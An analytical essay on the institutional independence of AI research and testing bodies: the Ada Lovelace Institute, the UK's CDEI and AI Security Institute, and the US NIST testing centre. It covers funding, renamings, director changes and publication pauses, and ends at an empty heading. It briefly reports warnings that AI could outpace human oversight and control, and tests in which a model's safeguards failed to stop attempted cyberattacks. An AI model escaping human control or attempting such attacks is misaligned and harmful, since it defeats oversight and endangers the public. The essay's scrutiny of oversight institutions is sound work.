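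It is unclear from the accounts and the published descriptions of the board's role who has the final say over the institute's publications. In its 2023 pack for chair candidates, the Ada Lovelace Institute asks board members to review and contribute to research outputs in support of its mission, but does not mention a power to approve or block a report. The legal position is clearer. Because the institute is not a legal person, the Foundation is the publisher, and anyone who sued over a report would have to sue the Foundation. Charity law also forbids the Foundation to support a political party, so someone has to check that criticism of a government does not go that far. The trustees therefore have legitimate reasons to see a risky report in advance, and since they are responsible for all the Foundation's activities, they could presumably stop it.

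The Foundation has little power over the institute's access to information, mainly because it can offer little access itself. It cannot grant security clearances or provide government files, and the institute has no legal right to demand anything from companies. Well-connected board members may help the institute get information. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Centre for Technomoral Futures Director is new Ada Lovelace Institute Oversight Board* reports that the Foundation appointed a research director from Google DeepMind and a responsible AI director from the consultancy Accenture. The 2018 brief asked members to speak independently of their other jobs, but a company's employee may still find it awkward to press for research that would hurt their employer. Much of the institute's work, such as its studies of public attitudes and AI in public services, does not require access to unreleased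 models. A body that tests such models would need far more help from its host or from the companies.

The trustees could close the institute, and no veto for the board or the founding partners appears in the accounts or role descriptions. So far the trustees have extended its life. The original £5 million was to last until 2023. In 2021, the year evaluators reported on the institute, the Foundation extended its commitment to 2026. The commitment now runs to 2029, the last year of the Foundation's seven-year financial framework. Fixed periods let the staff plan ahead, but the trustees reconsider the institute's future every few years without having to announce that they might close it. The board's tasks include assessing the institute's "longer-term operating model and structure", so it could in theory recommend that the institute become a separate legal entity.

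The Foundation has nearly as much formal power over the institute as a minister has over a directorate. It appoints the institute's leaders, employs its staff, provides most of its funding and can close it.

### Putting a minister in the trustees' place

If a secretary of state replaced the trustees and nothing else changed, the institute would be much less independent, even though its board would keep all its written powers. The minister would approve the board's terms of reference and appoint its members, as a minister did at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2021), a government body of the same period. The board would work within frameworks set by the minister and report to the minister once a year. A department would employ the staff and promise funding until 2029.

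The most important change would be that the host would have more to lose from the institute's findings. If the institute found that software for checking benefit claims treats disabled people unfairly, the trustees would see useful evidence, and perhaps a sign that the charity's money is doing some good. A minister whose government bought the software would face a bad headline and a question in Parliament. Such conflicts would be common, because the institute often studies the state. In 2025 it published *Learn fast and build things*, a briefing that drew on more than 30 of its reports about government uses of AI and data. The Foundation's annual report also repeats the institute's complaint about "a striking convergence" between the stated interests of major economies and those of very powerful technology companies, which a government department would probably not print in its own annual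 report.

The trustees don't stand for election, and no prime minister can dismiss them for causing embarrassment, so they gain almost nothing by hiding a failure of government policy. However, the public also can't remove them if they make bad decisions.

The endowment would be lost too, because a department is funded by money that Parliament votes each year, within limits that the Treasury sets. Even a minister who admired the institute might have to cut its funding to protect a hospital or a school, and the next minister would not have to keep a promise about 2029. The trustees face much less pressure of this kind. They spent about £2.1 million of the Foundation's own money on the institute in 2025, or 0.4% of the endowment, in a year when their investments gained £70 million. The endowment protects the institute from a government that wants to cut its funding, but it belongs to the Foundation,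 so it does not protect the institute from the trustees.

Charity law also protects the institute. Trustees must use the charity's property only for its purposes and put its interests before their own. If they suppressed a report to please someone in government, they would breach that duty, and the Charity Commission or a court could act. Ministers have legal duties too, and a court can strike down a decision that is irrational or made for an improper purpose. But ministers are supposed to pursue the government's programme, so a minister who moves researchers away from an awkward subject may be acting properly. Charity law protects the Foundation's purposes rather than any particular centre, so the trustees could lawfully close the institute and spend the money on nursery education, which also advances social well-being.

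In a stricter version of the experiment, the minister would become the sole trustee of the Nuffield Foundation, with the trust deed and the endowment intact. The Treasury could not take the money, and the law would forbid the minister to spend it for party advantage. Yet the minister could still appoint a cautious director, adopt a framework that excluded research on benefits software, or delay a report for another round of review. Each decision would have an innocent explanation, so the Charity Commission would struggle to prove a breach. The endowment and charity law therefore seem mainly to protect the institute's money and its broad purposes. Its freedom to choose its leaders and subjects and to publish its work appears to depend more on having a host with no reason to interfere.

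The trustees have interests of their own, but these are weak compared with those of a minister, whose career can be ended by a report about a failed government system. The Foundation lists damage to its reputation among its principal risks. It wants ministers to listen to its research, and it wants to keep the Department for Education's grant, which supports a language programme with 11,000 registered schools. A minister could threaten to withdraw that grant, although its loss would not directly reduce the institute's budget. The Foundation also had 72% of its investments in global shares at the end of 2025, probably including shares in some of the technology companies whose power the institute criticises. However, a report about one AI company would hardly affect the value of a portfolio spread across several fund managers and many countries.

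The trustees' restraint proves little, because they have seldom had a reason to interfere. The institute's criticism of governments and technology companies shows that it is free from them, but not how the trustees would react to a report that damaged the Foundation itself, for example one on AI tools in schools that cast doubt on a programme the Foundation had promoted. The accounts and announcements record no such case.

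If the Foundation abolished the separate board and kept the trustees, the institute would still have its money, its director and a host with little reason to interfere. It would lose expert criticism of its plans, a chair who can argue its case to the trustees each year, and a group of informed outsiders who might notice if someone changed its work for bad reasons. These are useful, but with a host like the Foundation the institute could probably remain independent without them.

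The same board would matter more under a minister, because there would be more interference to notice. Its members, like those of expert committees, would not depend on the minister for a living, and they could report interference to a newspaper or a parliamentary committee. But they could easily miss a softened conclusion or a subject that the director had dropped, because the later board meets only four or five times a year and its members give it no more than six days. The minister would also decide who got a second three-year term. If the members resigned in protest, they would embarrass the minister once, and the minister would then appoint their successors.

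## Boards inside a British ministry: the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the AI Security Institute

Two British bodies have had roughly the same arrangement as the Ada Lovelace Institute, but under a minister instead of trustees. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation advised the government on data and AI from 2018, and the AI Security Institute has tested advanced models since 2023. Each had a chair, a group of outside advisers and a host department, but neither was set up by an act of Parliament or had its own legal personality. The Centre's department absorbed it in January 2025, although ministers had once promised to make it independent by law. The institute is thriving and the Prime Minister quotes its warnings in public, yet within a year and a half ministers changed its name, the subjects it covers and its department.

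### The promise of a statute

Ministers announced the Centre in 2017 and opened a consultation on it in June 2018. They wanted an adviser that would look for gaps in the rules on data and AI, set out good practice and recommend action. In the June plan, the UK government promised to seek a "statutory footing" for the Centre as soon as possible, meaning an act of Parliament to establish it, and called this "critical" to its independence and authority. According to the transcript on Streetguide, Margot James, the digital minister, told the Commons that the Centre would be "totally independent of the Government in due course", and that it could become the world's leading authority on data ethics only then.

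More than 100 organisations and individuals replied, among them DeepMind, Ofgem and the Nuffield Foundation. Support for a statute was strong, but most thought it should wait until the Centre had tried out its functions, and they disagreed about which legal powers it would need. Ministers took this advice and set up an interim Centre that November. Their formal reply, the UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), repeated the promise of an act, "subject to securing the necessary approvals and legislative space". Waiting was sensible, since an act is hard to amend and, by the ministers' own account, no country had created such a body before, but it left other ministers to keep the promise.

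Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* dates the Centre's launch to June 2018, but ministers did not appoint its board, chaired by Roger Taylor, until November. Until the act came, the Centre was an advisory committee of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), staffed by DCMS civil servants. The chair answered to the secretary of state for the Centre's performance, and the two had to agree its work programme every year. A minister could therefore block a subject before work on it began.

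Under its terms of reference, the Centre was to give advice that was "independent, impartial, proportionate and evidence-based" and to consider how that advice would affect Britain's appeal to technology investors. An independent adviser can reasonably weigh such effects, but a minister could easily use the instruction to object to any advice that technology companies disliked.

The interim Centre's freedom to publish was better protected. Ministers promised to publish its reports, to respond to substantive recommendations within six months and to lay its annual report before Parliament. A minister who withheld an awkward report would have had to break a published promise. However, ministers could withdraw these promises, and three years later they withdrew one.

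### The decision of September 2021

In May 2021 the functions and legal status of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation were still undecided. The government had consulted on them again as part of its National Data Strategy, and the Centre's *Supporting new approaches to enable trustworthy data sharing and improve data access* (2021) said that details would come from DCMS. John Whittingdale, the minister for media and data, gave the government's answer on 10 September in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021).

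| | Plan of November 2018 | Decision of September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | An advisory committee for now, with an act of Parliament to follow | An expert committee, with no act planned |
| Main job | Find gaps in the rules, set out good practice and advise ministers | Put the government's data and AI policy into practice |
| Priorities | The chair agrees a yearly programme with the secretary of state | "Current government priorities" |
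| Account to Parliament | An annual report, which the secretary of state lays before Parliament | Only through the department |

In 2018 ministers gave the Centre a job that called for independence and promised a law to protect it. In 2021 Whittingdale argued that the Centre's status was adequate "given these new objectives and activities". His argument works only because he had just changed the objectives himself. The Centre's new job was to carry out government policy, which does not require independence from the government, so the reason for the law no longer applied.

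It would be unfair to call this censorship. Whittingdale cited an internal review and the public consultation, and none of the government's published explanations links the decision to a report that ministers disliked. A government may well prefer practical help with recruitment software or social care to another adviser in a field that some people already thought was crowded in 2018. Still, ministers needed only one written statement to give a body that was to become "totally independent" the primary role of putting their policy into practice.

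### The last board and the new name

The same statement announced a new advisory board. Ministers had recruited its members openly, and they made Edwina Dunn interim chair while they looked for a permanent one. The board closed just under two years later, on 9 September 2023, according to a notice on the minutes of its last meeting (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023). The Record reported that month that the government had disbanded the board without a public announcement.

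*Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (Camrose, 2023), a minister's written answer to a question in the Lords, gave a more routine explanation. The members' fixed terms ended that September, and the Centre would now draw on a broader pool of expertise from across DSIT, its new host. The dates support this account. "Disbanded" is also fair, because ministers could have renewed the terms or appointed successors and did neither. Letting the terms expire meant that nobody had to dismiss a member or give a reason.

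The minutes show some of what the Centre lost. Seven members met on 5 September under another interim chair, Neil Lawrence. They worried that a "surge" of work on the coming AI Safety Summit and a new AI taskforce had left the Centre's work on algorithmic transparency short of staff. That work helps the public find out how government bodies use algorithms. Whittingdale, the minister, attended as a guest, and members told him that the framing of the summit might be divisive. They also asked how the department would keep supporting the Centre given its competing AI priorities, and he thanked them for their feedback.

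These complaints can't have caused the closure, since the terms were about to end anyway. They do show how an advisory board can be useful. Its members saw early that the department's attention was moving elsewhere and told a minister so in person, and the Centre recorded this in public minutes, although the board had no power to stop the shift.

On 6 February 2024 the government renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, dropping "ethics" from the title and adding "adoption". The UK government (2024) now described it as a directorate that would support the department's mission of innovation and economic growth. It had about 33 full-time staff that spring. On 22 January 2025 the unit announced in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) that its work would move to the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services, and to a new AI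 Opportunities Unit.

Murray (2025), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, told MPs that the new name had not changed the Centre's remit. That may well be true, because Whittingdale had already changed the remit in 2021. It is less clear where the Centre's work went. Murray listed the Government Digital Service among the teams that inherited it, but another ministerial answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, said there was "no direct equivalence" between the functions of the unit and those of the service. In July 2026 the Government Digital Service moved to an enlarged DCMS, the Centre's first host, along with any of the Centre's work it had inherited.

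Ministers never needed a vote in Parliament for any of these steps. In law there had never been anything to abolish.

### From a taskforce to an institute

The taskforce that worried the Centre's board became the AI Security Institute. It grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace "surprising even to them". The companies that the institute tests therefore helped to prompt its creation. Their involvement was not sinister, since they had the relevant knowledge, but it was a more personal beginning than the Centre's twelve-week consultation.

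The Star dates the announcement to the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan to a Lords committee, gives more exact dates. Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, and the department published its functions and scope on 2 November. Donelan described the change as a transition from the Frontier AI Taskforce to "a more permanent structure". The government intended the institute to be permanent, but no legislation accompanied the change. Donelan also promised "publicly accountable" testing, which does not mean testing free from ministers' influence.

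Unlike the Centre, the institute started without any promise of a statute. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would give it statutory powers, Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems.

### Chair, directors and advisers

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, and people from national security. The institute lists these people among its strengths but does not mention any power for them to choose a director, approve a budget or block a change of remit. Judged by whether it can overrule the minister, the board is purely advisory.

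The director at that time, Adam Beaumont, was an interim appointment from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. By early September Henry de Zoete was director, and by November Nate Burnikell shared the title. In the meantime Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister. Hanretty and Koop would count a new head within six months of a change of government as a possible sign of political influence. It is weak evidence here, because an interim director has to be replaced eventually and the recruitment may have begun under Starmer.

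The institute's published material contains no general rule on who makes these appointments. The best evidence is *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), which the Cabinet Office published on 23 September 2026. The announcement includes statements by Burnham and by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, but does not mention an open competition or the advisory board. One would expect a department to announce an appointment to one of its directorates in this way.

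Leung's career shows how closely the institute and Downing Street have worked together. By May 2026 Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. As chief technology officer, Leung led technical work on the risks of AI models. The adviser's job also covered public services and economic growth, and Narayan credited Leung with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has marked out for data centres.

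The combination meant that a worrying test result could quickly reach the Prime Minister through someone who understood it, and that the institute had an ally when it needed money or computers. But a prime minister's adviser shares responsibility for the government's policy. If the institute had found a serious fault in a system that Leung had encouraged departments to adopt, Leung would have been on both sides of the argument. There is no sign that the dual role ever altered a finding, but outsiders had no way to check, and they would have had less need to if two people had held the posts.

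Leung left both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Having a position outside government should make it easier for Leung to disagree with ministers. However, Leung also became the institute's Vice-Chair and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, which runs the government's AI strategy. Leung would therefore be advising both bodies if they disagreed about a warning.

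### A minister changes the name and the subjects

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, he explained the change in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025). He wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any source, whether open or closed, and had launched a team inside it to work with the Home Office on studying the criminal use of AI. He also wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

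A governing board would normally make these decisions, or at least approve them. The letter doesn't refer to the institute's board. It mentions Bengio, who sits on the board, only as the leader of an international report on AI safety.

How much changed in practice is less clear. Kyle's press release, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute's work "won't change" but also listed the subjects the institute would leave alone. Hogarth supported Kyle, saying its focus had been on security from the start. But DSIT's founding paper had included bias among the harms to test for, and Donelan's letter had given a tool for analysing training data for bias as an example of what the institute might build.

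Both accounts can be right if the staff had done little work on bias by 2025. In that case Kyle stopped few projects and mainly ruled out work they might have done later. The institute kept other topics from the founding paper. It has since published a large study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people, and it still studies whether humans can keep control of AI systems, a topic many people would call safety rather than security.

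Kyle assured the committee that the department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Both had been projects of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose successor the department had said a month earlier it would break up. So after ministers removed the subject from one named body, it went to what was left of another, where it had no chair, advisers or website of its own. The work may have continued well, but outsiders would now find it much harder to notice if it stopped.

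Critics paid more attention to what Kyle had added. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objected to the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. AI Now, an American research group, saw the partnership as a turn towards military and intelligence uses of AI, which it thinks create security risks of their own. Whether or not that criticism is right, the choice was political. A board of outside scientists might have made the same choice, but it would have had to defend it on scientific grounds.

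The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic to use AI in public services and promised to seek more such deals with leading companies. The minister who decided what the institute would test was therefore also seeking deals with companies whose models it tests. Kyle's successors face the same temptation, and they too can add to the institute's work. Narayan (2026) did so in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, which gave the institute a significant role in technical standards. That may be a good use of its knowledge.

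### The move to the Cabinet Office

The AI Security Institute correctly states on GOV.UK, the government's main website, that "AISI is part of the Cabinet Office". On 30 November, the footer of the institute's own website still said that it belonged to DSIT, its former host.

The Cabinet Office announced the move on 22 July 2026, in a fact sheet on Burnham's reorganisation. It said that responsibility for AI strategy, for the use of AI in the public sector and for the institute "will move to the Cabinet Office", but gave no date for transferring staff or contracts. The change had evidently taken effect by 23 September, when the Cabinet Office announced Leung's appointment. A prime minister can reorganise departments without an act of Parliament. Where a law gives powers to a particular minister, the government usually transfers them by order, and it can use the same kind of order for property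 and contracts. The institute had no statutory powers to transfer, so its place in government depended on the Prime Minister's decision.

The institute's new host, the Cabinet Office, has more reason than the old one to care about its findings, which is both an advantage and a risk. The Cabinet Office serves the Prime Minister directly, and Narayan attends cabinet, so a warning can reach senior ministers quickly. But the Cabinet Office also leads the adoption of AI across the civil service. The same reorganisation created the AI Taskforce to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth, and Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports that Ollie Ilott, a senior civil servant, leads it. Narayan is also a minister in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which is supposed to help technology companies grow. A finding that a widely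 used model is unsafe would be inconvenient for nearly all of these people and departments.

*Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, by Dunlop at the Institute for Government, criticised the break-up of a department that was only three years old as short-termism. Such a move takes up managers' time even if no one intends harm. *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026) gives an example. Liam Byrne, who chairs that committee of MPs, asked in July to meet the AI Security Institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The institute did not reply properly until September, and then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. Byrne told de Zoete, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

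The request came in the month of the reorganisation, so confusion is a more likely explanation than evasion. Byrne still copied the complaint to Narayan, who answers for the institute to Parliament. Under the government's rules, civil servants who give evidence to a committee do so on behalf of their minister. The institute's directors cannot go to MPs in their own right if they think the minister is ignoring them.

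### The letter of 29 November 2026

The best evidence that the institute can speak frankly is a four-page letter from its two directors to Burnham, dated 29 November 2026. Burnham read parts of it the next day to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the transcript. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, but they believed that, on the current course, AI could improve faster than people's ability to "oversee and control" it, and that serious harm might follow.

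The directors also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). Burnham's office published the letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), that afternoon, and it went up on the institute's website the same day.

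Civil servants normally advise ministers in private, but two of them signed this public letter warning that AI may escape human control. They are frank about how little anyone knows, which suggests that they were not simply writing on the Prime Minister's behalf. The letter is also awkward for a government that wants more AI in public services and more investment from AI companies.

However, the Prime Minister wanted to hear it. Burnham had said in September that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain presides over the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He came to the committee with four principles for international rules, and had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a press release from the Prime Minister's Office calling for humans to keep control of AI, went online at 3.14 on Monday afternoon. The AI Security Institute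 (2026) letter, which had arrived on Sunday and supported the announcement, followed on the same website ten minutes later.

None of this makes the warning insincere, and the influence may have run mainly from the institute to Burnham, who told MPs that its advice had partly prompted the intervention. But even great influence would not make the institute independent, because a close adviser's influence may depend on the minister's trust and disappear when the minister stops listening.

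The timing limits how much the letter can show about the institute's independence. Suppose a fully independent institute would have published such a warning with a probability of 90%, and an obedient one with a probability of 80%, because the Prime Minister wanted it. The letter would then multiply the odds that the institute is independent by 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, which would move someone who started at 50% to about 53%. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones give a small change as long as the Prime Minister welcomed the message.

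A letter that contradicted the Prime Minister would be far more informative. The directors might warn, for example, that a system the Cabinet Office had bought for the civil service was unsafe, or that one of Burnham's four principles would not work. It would also matter who released the letter. Burnham told the committee "I will make this letter public", and that decision was the Prime Minister's. The directors' letter shows that they are free to give alarming advice, but it is still unknown whether they could publish such advice against the Prime Minister's wishes.

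### What the institute's freedom rests on

The AI Security Institute's ordinary publications are better evidence than the letter, because there are many of them and ministers are unlikely to have planned them all. For instance, the institute reports on its website that recent open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. This is unwelcome to anyone who hopes to control dangerous abilities by supervising a few companies. The institute also gives away much of its testing software, so outsiders can repeat some of its work.

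Ministers have had little reason to object, though. Most of the findings are about companies' models rather than the government's decisions, and a minister can present them as proof of competence. When the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Narayan said it "puts evidence, not speculation, at the heart of how we think about AI", according to Computer Weekly. Companies have more to lose from the tests, and they can refuse to cooperate. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* says Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the institute in 2026.

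The institute has more than 100 technical staff, at least three times the Centre's whole workforce in its last full year. Its leading scientists have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and could presumably do so again. This gives them real freedom, because a minister who pressured them would risk losing people the civil service could not easily replace, and news of their departure would spread quickly in a small field. It protects the best-known researchers most, and the policy and operations staff much less.

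The institute's other great advantage is its funding. In June 2026 it reported receiving £66 million a year, about 23 times what the Ada Lovelace Institute spent in 2025, along with "long-term resourcing commitments" and priority access to public supercomputers. A minister is unlikely to spend so much on a body only to ignore it. But the institute was then part of DSIT, which a month later was being wound up. The Cabinet Office may honour every commitment, though the institute could not sue it for breaking them. A large budget also gives the institute more to lose by displeasing whoever provides it.

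Ministers took away the Centre's independence mainly by changing its remit. Whittingdale turned it from an adviser into a team that carried out policy, which left its board with little to exercise independent judgement on. Ministers then let the board's terms run out, and by the time they ended the Centre itself, there was little independence left to defend. Control of publication seems to have played no part, so a rule that protected only the Centre's reports would not have saved it.

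The institute's record so far looks similar to the Centre's in two respects. Kyle used the power over its remit in 2025, and Burnham used the power over its existence in 2026, though only to move it. Neither decision did it obvious harm. Its budget and staff have made it much stronger than the Centre, and a prime minister who called it "a global asset" in November is unlikely to close it soon. But in 2018 the Centre also had a secretary of state who boasted that no other country had anything like it, and within three years the government had dropped its promise to give the Centre a statute.

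Control over publication would probably decide a serious dispute between the institute and ministers. Neither the institute's GOV.UK page nor its own account of its work mentions a right to publish without ministers' consent. A minister who wanted less bad news could achieve that with one more security review of a report, without reorganising or renaming the institute again. The staff who wrote the report could resign in protest, but they might not be free to disclose its contents, because former civil servants still have a duty of confidentiality.

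## A research centre inside a technical agency: the American case

The American government's AI testing centre is further from its minister than the British institute is, because it belongs to a scientific agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. Being inside a respected agency does not seem to have kept politics away from the centre. In 2026, it lost two directors between April and July, officials restricted what it could publish, and its staff reportedly began answering to the White House.

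### The layers above the centre

NIST, which Congress founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, works on measurement and writes technical standards, most of them voluntary. Companies can show it their products without much fear because it does not license or fine them. This helps NIST's AI testing centre, which has no legal right to see a model. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also compares American models with foreign ones and looks for hidden weaknesses in models from rival countries.

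The centre must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This is diplomatic work, and it fits badly with testing, because evidence that an American model is dangerous is also an argument for regulating it.

The centre's director answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president. The centre has no legal personality and is much like a British directorate, although the Associated Press called it "an independent division" of the Commerce Department in a story that ABC News carried in November. Unlike NIST, the centre has no act of its own, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law sets out its responsibilities.

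NIST's scientists have resisted a commerce secretary before. In 1953 Sinclair Weeks forced out Allen Astin, the director of what was then the National Bureau of Standards, after its tests found that a battery additive called AD-X2 was useless. Scientists inside and outside the bureau protested, and Weeks took Astin back within months. The bureau's reputation evidently protected it. Other scientists would find it harder to defend the centre's results, because few outsiders can test an unreleased AI model, whereas anyone could buy AD-X2 and repeat the test.

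### Three names in three years

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick acted "under the direction of President Trump", according to NIST (2025). Britain had also removed the word "safety" from its institute's name less than four months earlier.

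The centre stayed in NIST. In a statement for an advocacy group, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the change as a continuation of the "core mission under a new name". That was a fair reading, since two people familiar with the centre told Transformer a year later that it was still testing and studying advanced models as it had under Biden. However, the secretary had changed the name simply by announcing it, and could have changed the centre's work the same way.

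The centre's present name follows an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump was replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use. NIST last updated its general page on AI, now headed *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order, and by mid-October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

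The second renaming was part of Trump's change to the vocabulary of the whole government, so it is no sign of displeasure with the centre. It is still odd for an agency whose job is to define terms exactly. Most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than any human, and NIST now has to use the word in technical guidance about ordinary systems.

### Three heads between April and July

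In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre. Burns left within days, and accounts of the departure differ. Transformer says the White House intervened four days after Burns started, and that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns had been asked to resign.

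Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported the department's milder version, that it had picked somebody else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve. Both accounts could be true if the White House objected and the department carried out its wishes. The department must have known Burns had worked at Anthropic when it made the offer, although it would have been reasonable to worry about a director having to test a former employer's models.

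The replacement was Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that, according to public reports, the White House had ousted both directors, but he also wrote in the same letter that Fall had resigned. The official's explanation may be true, but if so, the department failed to find a permanent director in three months.

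Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director of the centre. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November, almost four months after the resignation.

Having the head of NIST in charge could help the centre, because Raman deals directly with the secretary and has more standing than the head of a small unit. But Raman is also responsible for the rest of NIST, and a quarrel over one report might cost its laboratories more than the centre's budget. The arrangement also removes a protection, because a director under pressure from the department could normally appeal to the head of NIST, and for now Raman holds both posts.

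Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. Transformer puts the total at about $15 million, because the centre also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. The British institute receives roughly six times as much.

### The pause in publishing

In May 2026 the centre still seemed to be gaining influence. It published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). So the secretary influenced the terms on which the centre gets access to models, as well as who leads it. Later that month, according to Transformer,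 the department removed the part of its website describing the three new agreements and gave no reason.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. He gave the job to the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The head of the NSA decides when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026). The centre kept all its formal tasks, but part of the most sensitive testing was now assigned to organisations that usually work in secret.

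A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much of that work the public should see. A pause is defensible on security grounds because several agencies had to agree on what to keep secret.

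Yet the centre kept publishing some results. In July it released *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (NIST, 2026), which describes the Chinese company's model as probably the most capable with downloadable weights at the time of the model's release. The same month the centre and the British institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during their tests.

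The centre also continued to publish guidance. In October the centre and the two security agencies wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take significant actions without being told to. In late November the centre released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment. "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for example in making a weapon. The Associated Press was therefore too sweeping when it wrote that the centre had "stopped publishing its research".

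The gap seems to be narrower and to concern unreleased American models, which the public learns least about and hardly anyone else can test. Both July assessments are about Chinese models. NIST's list of AI news shows no assessment of any model after Kimi K3, though the list omits the GLM-5.2 assessment and may be incomplete in other ways.

Transformer reported a similar gap in the companies' documents. OpenAI's account of its GPT-5.6 model and Anthropic's account of its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American centre. The American testers may have found less because they have less money and fewer staff, or they may have passed on their findings privately.

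Security does not fully explain which findings the centre published. Cyber results are the most obvious candidates for secrecy, yet the centre published some about Kimi K3 after the pause began. Khanna, citing press reports, complained that it no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Such findings would hardly help an attacker, and under Trump's own AI plan the centre was to publish them "as appropriate". The centre may have stopped testing for propaganda, and Khanna also asked whether it had.

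Congress's questions began in June, not in August as the Associated Press reports, and they came first from the President's own party. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Budd praised its work on the weaknesses of Chinese models, so a pause that hid such work would have hurt a cause the administration shares. The July assessments may have been a response to complaints like this one, or officials may never have meant the pause to cover Chinese models.

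On 4 August five Democratic senators pressed the administration over its "opaque standards" for judging whether a model threatens national security, as Senator Warner's office reported in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Nine days later, Khanna's letter asked Lutnick to give by 1 September the specific justification for removing the directors, taking down the description of the agreements and blocking the reports.

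### Reporting to the White House

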